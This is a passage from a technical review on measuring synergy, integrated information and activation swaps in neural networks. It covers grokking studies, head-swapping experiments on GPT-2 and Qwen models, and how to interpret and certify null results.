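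*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) tracked synergy through this change. The networks learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97, training on 40% of the 9,409 possible sums. Each network had about 73,000 weights, and the training answers amount to only about 25,000 bits, so the networks had plenty of room to memorise them.

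The measure was O-information. For n variables, written together as Z, it is

Ω = (n − 2) H(Z) + Σ [H(Z_j) − H(Z without Z_j)].

O-information is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy dominates. It is 1 bit for three copies of a coin flip and −1 bit for two independent flips together with their exclusive-or.

Clauw and colleagues sorted the 250 hidden neurons into ten groups, putting neurons with similar activity together, then searched every combination of groups for the lowest and highest O-information. They took the lowest value as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy.

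Clauw and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. With low weight decay, redundancy started high and synergy low. Synergy then rose while redundancy fell, after which both fell and then both rose again. Finally, synergy fell and redundancy rose as accuracy on new sums improved. With more weight decay, the stages where both fell and both rose did not occur. They interpret the rise in synergy as the network combining features into a general solution, and the later fall as the network removing interactions that are no longer necessary.

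The networks that grokked had an early peak in synergy, while those with much higher weight decay had lower synergy and never grokked. Clauw and colleagues suggest that an early peak might predict grokking, but say that confirming this needs more models and statistical tests. The networks that failed are also a poor control. With the reported learning rate, the usual version of their training algorithm would multiply every weight by 0.7 at each step in one failed setting and by −0.5 in the other, before adding the correction for errors. Networks whose weights shrink that much at each step may never have memorised the training sums. If so, the peak might only separate networks that learned something from those that learned nothing.

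*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026), which studies a different early signal, raises a related objection. In all 179 of its runs that grokked, the network memorised the training set first. Any quantity that changes during memorisation will therefore change before grokking, even if it has nothing to do with the general solution. Networks that memorise equally well but never generalise, for instance because they are trained on random answers, would be a useful control.

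Clauw and colleagues also extracted the neurons in the most synergistic groups and trained them with all the others set to zero. In one setting, this smaller network generalised sooner than the original. But in the networks where synergy had led directly to generalisation, the remaining neurons did nearly as well by themselves, so the test gives little reason to think that the synergistic ones were special.

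### Other attempts to track generalisation

Later studies give conflicting results on whether synergy rises when a network generalises. *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues, 2025) found that redundancy peaked at grokking, while a model that overfitted remained synergistic. The study used a classifier borrowed from quantum physics and measured O-information between its three output scores (for dresses, sneakers and bags), not between its internal units. When such a classifier becomes reliable, one score is high and the other two are low for nearly every image, so the scores become easier to predict from each other. The redundancy may therefore reflect correct answers, regardless of how the classifier reached them.

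Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a reservoir to predict signals from several chaotic systems. They passed the signals through a narrow layer and summarised that layer with three numbers. Their measure is the information these numbers carry about their own next values, minus the summed information that each reservoir neuron carries about those values.

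The measure fell early in training and then rose to a maximum. Networks with higher values generalised better. Rajpal and Goodman call the two stages memorisation and generalisation, but prediction error fell throughout, so the error doesn't independently show when one stage ended and the other began. Like whole-minus-sum, the measure subtracts redundant information once for every neuron that carries it, so an increase in redundancy could explain the early fall.

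Hopfield networks, which are designed to store patterns, give different evidence. Their units settle into whichever stored pattern is most like their starting state, so the network can complete a memory from a fragment. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) describes networks of 100 neurons trained to make their information redundant. They recalled every pattern perfectly up to about 1.6 patterns per neuron. Beyond that point, recall collapsed and small amounts of synergy appeared. These networks had no general rule to learn, and synergy in them was a sign that memory was failing.

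Riedl and Rosas propose a test that could answer this question for grokking. They predict that the O-information of a network's hidden units will switch from positive to negative during the jump in accuracy on new inputs, and that penalizing O-information will delay the jump. Their hypothesis fails if O-information instead drifts smoothly along with training accuracy. Clauw and colleagues' results are discouraging, since synergy fell and redundancy rose as their networks' accuracy on new sums improved. But they tracked the extremes across combinations of groups, not the value for the whole layer, so this isn't a direct test. They also estimated entropy with a Gaussian method that can miss dependence such as exclusive-or.

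Researchers can follow grokking more directly if they know what the general solution looks like. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) derives its measures from a mechanism found by reverse-engineering trained networks. Because such measures are based on the procedure the network actually uses, they avoid the ambiguity of synergy. But as Clauw and colleagues point out, somebody has to work out the procedure first, and the resulting measure applies only to that task.

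### Swapping activations

An intervention can test whether a network uses a piece of information before anyone understands the whole procedure. In the swapping experiments on running parity by He and colleagues, introduced in the first section, a network reads three bits, such as 1, 0, 1, and separately reads three others, such as 1, 0, 0. The researchers take the state from the first run and replace the activations of some hidden units with those from the second. The network then reads three more bits, such as 0, 1, 1.

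Without the swap, the network should report an even number of ones, because the first run and the ending contain two each. If the swapped units carry the running parity, it should report an odd number, because the second run contains only one. He and colleagues tested every set of units on all 512 combinations of two beginnings and an ending, and looked for the smallest set that made the output follow the second run more than 90% of the time.

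The 90% threshold is less strict than it sounds, because half the combinations have beginnings with the same parity and would succeed without any swap. To pass, a set of units has to change the answer in more than 80% of the other half.

A success is still informative. If the network's state identified the exact beginning, a mixture of two units from one run and four from another would usually match neither, and the network would have no stored answer for it. Instead, the later steps used a few units as a summary that they could combine with different endings, and this kind of reuse distinguishes a procedure from a list of 64 answers.

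He and colleagues then made similar swaps in language models, using attention heads as the units. In the name-completion task, a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In the second prompt, Mary is repeated instead, so the correct continuation is "John". They replaced the outputs of some heads at the last token and checked which name the model then preferred. They did the same with questions about countries' capitals. Here the two prompts always have different answers, so swapping nothing would almost never succeed.

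| Task | Network | Smallest set that passes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Running parity | 30 recurrent networks with 6 hidden units | 2 units in ten networks, 3 in nineteen, 4 in one |
| Name completion | GPT-2 small | 3 heads |
| Name completion | five models with GPT-2 small's design | 2 heads in each |
| Capitals | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 3 heads |
| Capitals | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 2 heads |
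| Capitals | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 3 heads |

All these networks were at least 98.9% accurate on their tasks, and the three Qwen models were at least 99.9% accurate on capitals. The five models with GPT-2 small's design differed only in the random numbers used in training. In each of them, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was enough, but in GPT-2 small no pair was enough.

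These results show that the rest of the model uses the information the two heads carry, because swapping those heads reliably changes the answer to the one from the other prompt. A measure of storage or synergy can't show this, because it is computed from recordings, which show only that information is present.

### What swapping leaves open

The number of heads doesn't distinguish lookup from computation. Recalling a capital is lookup, while completing a sentence with the right name requires using the sentence's structure, because the answer depends on which name appears twice. Yet both tasks needed two or three heads. By the last token, the model may have done most of the processing elsewhere, and the swapped heads may only be passing on the result. A swap there shows where the answer passes through, but not how the model arrived at it.

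The size of a set also depends on the threshold. Of the five models with the same design, some needed three heads and others two when the threshold was 95% instead of 90%. In one of them, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed above 97%. A change in circuit size therefore doesn't necessarily mean a change of method. He and colleagues also warn against testing many sets on a small sample and reporting the best. With 100 prompts, this led to a false claim 38% of the time when the best set's true score was half a percentage point below the threshold.

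Statistical measures can help researchers choose which parts of a network to swap or remove. In *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) ranked the 12 units of small recurrent networks by how much information each relayed from input to output. They checked the ranking by setting groups of units to zero, and report that the highest-ranked units were the ones the network depended on. In some networks, the information moved from unit to unit during the delay before the output, so a ranking from one time step may not hold at the next.

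Researchers can also intervene on the weights, where any lookup table must be stored. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) ranks directions of change in the weights by how strongly a small step in each affects the network's outputs. Keeping only the highest-ranked directions in certain layers removed memorised answers and sometimes improved performance on tasks that benefit from generalisation. This suggests that one network can contain both memorised and general solutions, so whether it computes an answer or looks it up may depend on the input. The separation was clearer when the researchers calculated the ranking from cleaned-up data, and they don't present the method as a general way to edit models.

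The most direct test for computation is to change an intermediate result that a lookup table wouldn't need. Suppose a model correctly names the capital of the country that contains Lyon. It could have memorised a link from Lyon to Paris, or it could first identify France and then recall France's capital. A researcher could find the activations that seem to represent France and replace them with those from a prompt about Milan. If the model then answered "Rome", and the same swap worked for many other cities, it would be combining two stored facts through a reusable step.

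If the model still answered "Paris", the result would be harder to interpret. The model might have memorised the link, or the researcher might have replaced the wrong activations. The model could also have a second copy of "France" in other heads. Or it might use both methods, with the direct link supplying the answer when the swap disrupted the other route.

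## What does a null result on a competent model show?

A failed swap, a storage score of zero, and a Φ no higher than a control's are all null results, and they are equally ambiguous. How much any of them should change our minds depends mainly on how often the measure gives a null result for networks that do have the property.

### How far one null moves the odds

Suppose a model does so well on new inputs that we put the chance that it processes them at 99%. Suppose also that a test gives a null result for 60% of the systems that process their input and for 95% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 such models, 9,900 process their input, and 5,940 of these get a null result. Of the other 100, 95 get a null result. So 95 of the 6,035 null results come from models that don't process their input, and a null result raises the chance that a model doesn't process its input from 1% to about 1.6%.

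Now suppose the test missed only 1% of the systems that process their input. Those systems would produce 99 nulls instead of 5,940, and the chance that a system with a null result does not process its input would be 95 in 194, or about 49%. The model and its score are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the quality of the test.

A researcher has to try a test on many networks that definitely have the property to know that it misses so few systems. If the test detects the property in all of the first 20, its miss rate could plausibly still be as high as 14%, and at that rate a null result would leave only a 6% chance that the network does no processing. The researcher would need 299 detections in a row to claim a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

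Repeating a weak test helps only if the repetitions fail independently. Ten independent nulls from the test that misses processing 60% of the time would raise the chance of no processing from 1% to about 50%. But if the test misses a memory because it doesn't measure the key-value cache, it will miss that memory all ten times, so the last nine nulls add almost no evidence.

When the architecture forces a zero, as with φ on a feed-forward diagram, all 10,000 models get a null result, so the chance that a model does no processing stays at 1%.

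The 99% applies to processing in the functional sense. Competence is weaker evidence that a model uses a general procedure. If we started at 50% on that question, and the test again gave a null 60% of the time when the model uses such a procedure and 95% of the time when it doesn't, a null would raise the chance that it doesn't to 61%.

### Six explanations and how to check them

| Explanation of the null | Check |
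|---|---|
| Wrong units or time scale | Repeat with other units, groups of units and time lags |
| Memory outside the recorded activity | Add the cache to the system, or replace its entries and watch the answer |
| Redundancy cancels synergy | Estimate the two separately, under at least two redundancy rules |
| Too little data | Plant a signal of known size and try to recover it from the same amount of data |
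| Feed-forward solution | Trace the connections; without loops, φ had to be zero |
| Memorisation | Test inputs that no stored table could cover, and change intermediate results |

In the last two rows, unlike the others, the null result may be correct. A null result might even be a useful clue that a network has memorised its answers.

Measuring storage at the wrong time scale can miss a perfect memory. Suppose a unit always repeats its state from three steps earlier, and a researcher records many runs from random starting states. Active information storage is 0 bits when computed with a history of one or two steps, but 1 bit with a history of three.

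The choice of which units to measure together matters as much. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) studies networks in which each unit noisily copies one other unit. Four such units could form a single ring, or two separate pairs that swap states. If all four units are on, both arrangements give the same probabilities for the next state. But the ring is integrated as a whole, while the two pairs together have a φ of zero, because a cut between them loses nothing. Each pair is still integrated by itself, which a researcher who measured only the whole network would miss. If its units copy correctly 90% of the time, each pair has a φ of 0.30 bits (with the cap), as calculated earlier for the noisy swapping pair.

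Barrett and colleagues list three choices that affect the result in integrated information theory: how to divide the system into components, how long a time step to use, and what counts as a component's state. The theory uses whichever choices give the highest value, so a zero under one set of choices doesn't settle what the theory implies about the system.

Redundancy can cancel synergy in measures other than whole-minus-sum. One test of emergence that Riedl and Rosas describe takes the information that a summary of the whole system gives about its own next value, then subtracts the information that each part gives about that value. The test therefore subtracts information that several parts share more than once.

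Raw information estimates are usually too high when there is too little data, so researchers often subtract the score of shuffled data. But in a small sample, the shuffled scores vary so much that a weak but real effect can be indistinguishable from them, which makes the corrected result null.

### What finite experiments can certify

These checks show where a null result might come from, but not whether an experiment could have found the property. He and colleagues developed a theory for determining this for any precise claim about a mechanism, such as "φ is above 0.5 bits" or "some pair of attention heads carries the answer".

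In their theory, a certificate is a rule for deciding when the evidence is strong enough to assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability of asserting it under this rule is at most the error level α, often 5%, however long the experiment runs and whatever the true mechanism is.

A claim is hard to certify when some mechanism for which it is false would produce nearly the same data as the true one. He and colleagues measure this by an information distance,

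D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σ w_a KL(P_a(θ) ‖ P_a(θ′)) ],

where θ is the true mechanism, θ′ is any mechanism that makes the claim false (or the limit of such mechanisms), a is a type of trial, and w_a is the share of trials of that type. P_a(θ) gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes. The KL term is the average evidence that one trial provides for θ over θ′. So D* is the evidence per trial against the hardest rival to rule out, when the researcher divides the trials between types in the best way.

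A certificate that is sure to assert the true claim eventually needs an average of at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. With natural logarithms and an error level of 5%, the numerator is about 3. He and colleagues also prove that an experiment can approach this limit as α becomes very small, even if the researcher knows nothing about the mechanism in advance.

For instance, take the claim that swapping a certain set of heads changes the answer more than 90% of the time. The hardest rival is a set that succeeds exactly 90% of the time. If the true rate is 95%, then

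D* = 0.95 log(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.0167,

and the minimum is about 180 trials. If the true rate is 91%, D* is about 0.00057 and the minimum is about 5,200. The claim is equally true in both cases, but a researcher who stopped after 1,000 trials would probably have a null in the second.

The measured number of interventions varied just as widely. In GPT-2 small, the best three heads changed the answer 90.5% of the time, and certifying that their success rate was above 90% took a median of 93,916 interventions. In another model of the same design, the best two heads succeeded 97.5% of the time, and the same certification took only 391 interventions.

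If D* is zero, no amount of data helps, because some rival mechanism produces data identical to the true mechanism's, or as close to it as one likes. A rule that rarely certifies the claim for the rival must then rarely certify it for the true mechanism. He and colleagues prove that the chance of certifying a true claim is at most α in this case. With an error level of 5%, at least 95% of such experiments end without a certificate even though the property is present. A researcher faces this problem when trying to show from inputs and outputs alone that the recurrent network in the same-function pair is integrated.

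A certificate can also fail because the researcher chose a poor statistic. He and colleagues proved that φ is above 1.004 bits for every network within a certain range of transition probabilities. One valid test estimates all 64 probabilities and certifies that φ is above 1.004 bits only if every plausible value lies within that range. This test needed 7.5 million observed transitions, and it always gives a null result for networks outside the range, even though some of them also have a φ above 1.004 bits. A test aimed directly at the claim certified such networks too, and needed a median of about 39,000 transitions for a network inside the range. The comparison slightly favors the direct test, which assumes that the researcher already knows the wiring and that every unit computes a parity.

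### One missing unit

Leaving one unit out of a recording can reduce D* to zero. In He and colleagues' four-unit parity network, a researcher sets all the units to a known state, lets the network update once and records three of them. Each recorded unit computes its parity correctly about 82% of the time. The fourth unit's reliability affects only its own unrecorded next state, so the data are the same whether that unit is perfect or no better than chance.

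φ depends heavily on that reliability. It is 0 if the fourth unit is a coin flip, and 1.13 bits if it is exactly as reliable as the others. Any procedure whose 95% intervals really contain the true value 95% of the time must therefore give intervals at least 1.02 bits wide on average, however many trials it uses. The highest possible φ for a four-unit system is 1.21 bits, so such an interval is nearly useless.

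The equal reliabilities exaggerate the problem because they put the network at one of the ties where φ jumps. The recurrent network in the same-function pair has four different reliabilities. If a researcher leaves out its most reliable unit, the interval must be at least 0.30 bits wide, which is smaller but still exceeds the network's φ of 0.28 bits.

Waiting one more step solves this problem, since the fourth unit's errors then affect the recorded units. Waiting isn't enough when two units are unrecorded. In a five-unit network of this kind, two unrecorded units that are right 70% and 90% of the time produce the same recordings, of any length, as two that are right 75% and 82% of the time. About a third of φ stays undetermined. Setting one of the unrecorded units by intervention is enough to tell the two cases apart.

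Researchers can usually record every unit in an artificial network, so they rarely have to accept this limit. But they often leave units out for convenience, for instance by recording attention heads without the feed-forward networks between them. An integration score of zero from such a recording may be compatible with a wide range of true values.

### Why absence needs its own certificate

Failing to certify that φ is above 0.5 bits does not certify that it is below 0.5 bits. The claim that φ is below 0.5 bits has a different set of rivals, so it has its own D* and its own resource requirements. If the data are compatible with every value from 0 to 1.13 bits, a researcher can't certify either claim.

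An experiment with noisy data can at best establish that φ is below a stated threshold, not that it is exactly zero. For example, adding a very weak connection from the last unit of a noisy chain back to the first can make φ slightly positive while hardly changing the data.

Even that can be difficult, because φ can jump between almost identical networks. Lower bounds can still be reliable near a jump. From 65,536 transitions, He and colleagues certified that φ was above 0.31 bits in every simulated dataset, on both sides of the jump. But a null result requires an upper bound. A network with a φ of 0.33 bits can be almost identical to one with a φ of 1.13 bits, so a valid upper bound for the first would usually have to be high enough to cover the second. For one extremely close pair, He and colleagues calculate that estimating φ to within 0.2 bits with 95% reliability would take nearly 10²⁴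 transitions.

Claims of absence also tend to cover more cases. A researcher can show that some set of three heads carries an answer by finding one such set, but showing that no pair does requires ruling out every pair. When the smallest Qwen2.5 model recalled countries' capitals, He and colleagues used 100 interventions to certify that three heads were enough, 800 to certify that no single head was enough, and 114,148 to rule out every pair.

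All 118 of these claims of absence succeeded. They were possible because "no pair of heads passes 90%" specifies a threshold and a finite list of candidates, and an intervention can test each candidate. "This model doesn't integrate information" specifies no threshold and no candidates to test.

### A null worth reporting

Suppose a researcher wants to report that a language model doesn't keep a person's name in its activations during 500 tokens of unrelated text. The storage measure gives the same score whether or not the text begins with a name. Five additions would make this null result much more informative.

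The researcher could create a system known to have the property by adding a fixed vector representing the name to the activations at all 500 tokens, then apply the measure to it. If the result is still null, the measure can't detect what the researcher is looking for.

The researcher could then find the smallest effect the measure can reliably detect by weakening the added vector until the measure misses it more than 5% of the time. With a null result, the researcher could report that the model keeps no signal of this kind stronger than that limit, rather than that it keeps none. The limit applies only to signals like the added one, so it is worth adding several kinds, including one that appears only in combinations of units.

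Running an untrained copy of the model, with random weights, on the same text shows how much of the score comes from the text itself. If the trained and untrained models score the same, the measure may be responding mainly to regularities in English.

The researcher could train two small transformers to recall names equally well, but prevent one from attending more than 50 tokens back. The restricted model has to pass a more distant name along through the activations of later tokens, while the other can retrieve it directly from the cache. If the measure scores the two models alike, it doesn't distinguish these mechanisms, and a null result on the larger model doesn't show which one that model uses.

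An intervention could test whether the model retrieves the name directly from the cache. Replacing the name's entries in the cache should change the answer. If replacing the activations at the tokens in between has no effect, the model evidently retrieves the name without relying on those tokens, which would explain the null result.

He and colleagues add a safeguard that would also be useful for null results. Before the first live intervention in their language-model audits, they registered each claim and predicted how many interventions it would need. The actual number fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certified claims. A researcher who registered in advance how much data it would take to detect a real effect could not be accused of stopping early when a null result appeared.

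The perturbational complexity index, used in research on human consciousness, measures how varied the brain's electrical response is after a magnetic pulse. According to Barrett and colleagues, it is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness, and doctors have used it to assess patients with brain injuries. No formula links the index to Φ, but a low reading is still informative because researchers have tested the index on people whose condition they knew. Nobody has a comparable collection of language models whose integration is known.

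### How Li's null compares

Li did usefully compare good answers with poor ones, and Φ with a simpler summary of the same data. Li also repeated the analysis with the answers joined in different orders.

But the main text reports no tests on an untrained copy or on a system known to be integrated, no smallest detectable effect, and no intervention on the models. Li could have run a positive control by taking a four-unit network with a known Φ, converting its states into vectors with 4,096 dimensions, and checking whether the same reduction still gave the right value.

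One of Li's criteria required Φ to be higher for the better answers on more than 80% of the questions. The task about hints had 13 usable questions, so Φ had to be higher on at least 11. If Φ really is higher for the better answers on three-quarters of all such questions, and the questions are independent, a set of 13 would meet this criterion only about a third of the time. If Φ is higher on 90% of them, the set would meet it about 87% of the time. The criterion could therefore reliably detect only a very consistent difference, and a result also had to meet Li's other two criteria.

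### What a sound null establishes

Suppose a null does meet the standard. What it establishes depends on the sense of processing.

A null result shows nothing new about whether the model is processing in the functional sense. That depends on how the model performs on new inputs, which no internal measurement can change.

In the informational sense, a sound null result rules out one operation at one place and time scale. If input-corrected storage is zero for a whole layer over a history of 50 tokens, that layer's activity doesn't carry information forward over that period beyond what the current input supplies, though the cache or another layer might. Such a result can still help rule out candidate algorithms.

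It is harder to tell from a null result whether the network follows a general procedure. Low synergy is compatible with both a rule and a lookup table, as in a network that copies the first bit of its input. A null result from an intervention is more specific. If no pair of heads carries the answer, any explanation that relies on a pair is wrong, but the model could still be using a general procedure that involves more heads.

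For the integrative sense, an exact φ of zero shows that the system can be cut in some way without losing anything, given those units, that time step and the system's current state. This finding holds for the system as described but doesn't extend to smaller groups of units or to other descriptions, and Barrett and colleagues say that nobody has investigated how to search all the descriptions that the theory requires. A low value of a proxy shows even less, and it isn't a reliable sign of poor processing. In 7 of the 27 experiments on living neurons by Mayama and colleagues, accuracy tended to be lower when their integration measure was higher.

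### The case for taking nulls seriously

If a positive score counts as evidence of processing, a null has to count against it, at least slightly, even when the null has many other possible explanations. A researcher who accepts the positive scores and dismisses the nulls will be biased toward finding processing. In the invented case at the start of this section, a positive score is eight times as likely from a system that processes its input as from one that doesn't (40% against 5%), and a null is about 1.6 times as likely from a system that doesn't (95% against 60%).

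The explanations for a missed detection can also be tested. Each time a check finds nothing, one of them becomes less likely, and the test behaves more like the one that misses 1% than the one that misses 60%. Once a researcher has varied the units, included the cache and recovered a planted signal from the same amount of data, the claim that the measure missed the processing needs evidence of its own.

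The starting figure of 99% may be too high as well. A model can do well on a benchmark because the questions leaked into its training data, or because superficial cues reveal the answers. If the chance of processing were 80% instead, a null from the test that misses processing only 1% of the time would raise the chance of no processing to 96%. A surprising null is therefore a good reason to test the model on harder and newer inputs.

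Finally, if a model clearly does a task but has no integration, the result counts against the theory that the task requires integration, rather than against the model's competence. The better the evidence that the model is competent, the stronger the case against the theory. For example, if a language model solved competition mathematics without a synergistic core in its middle layers, this would be strong evidence that such problems don't require one, provided that the same measure had passed its controls and found the core in similar models.
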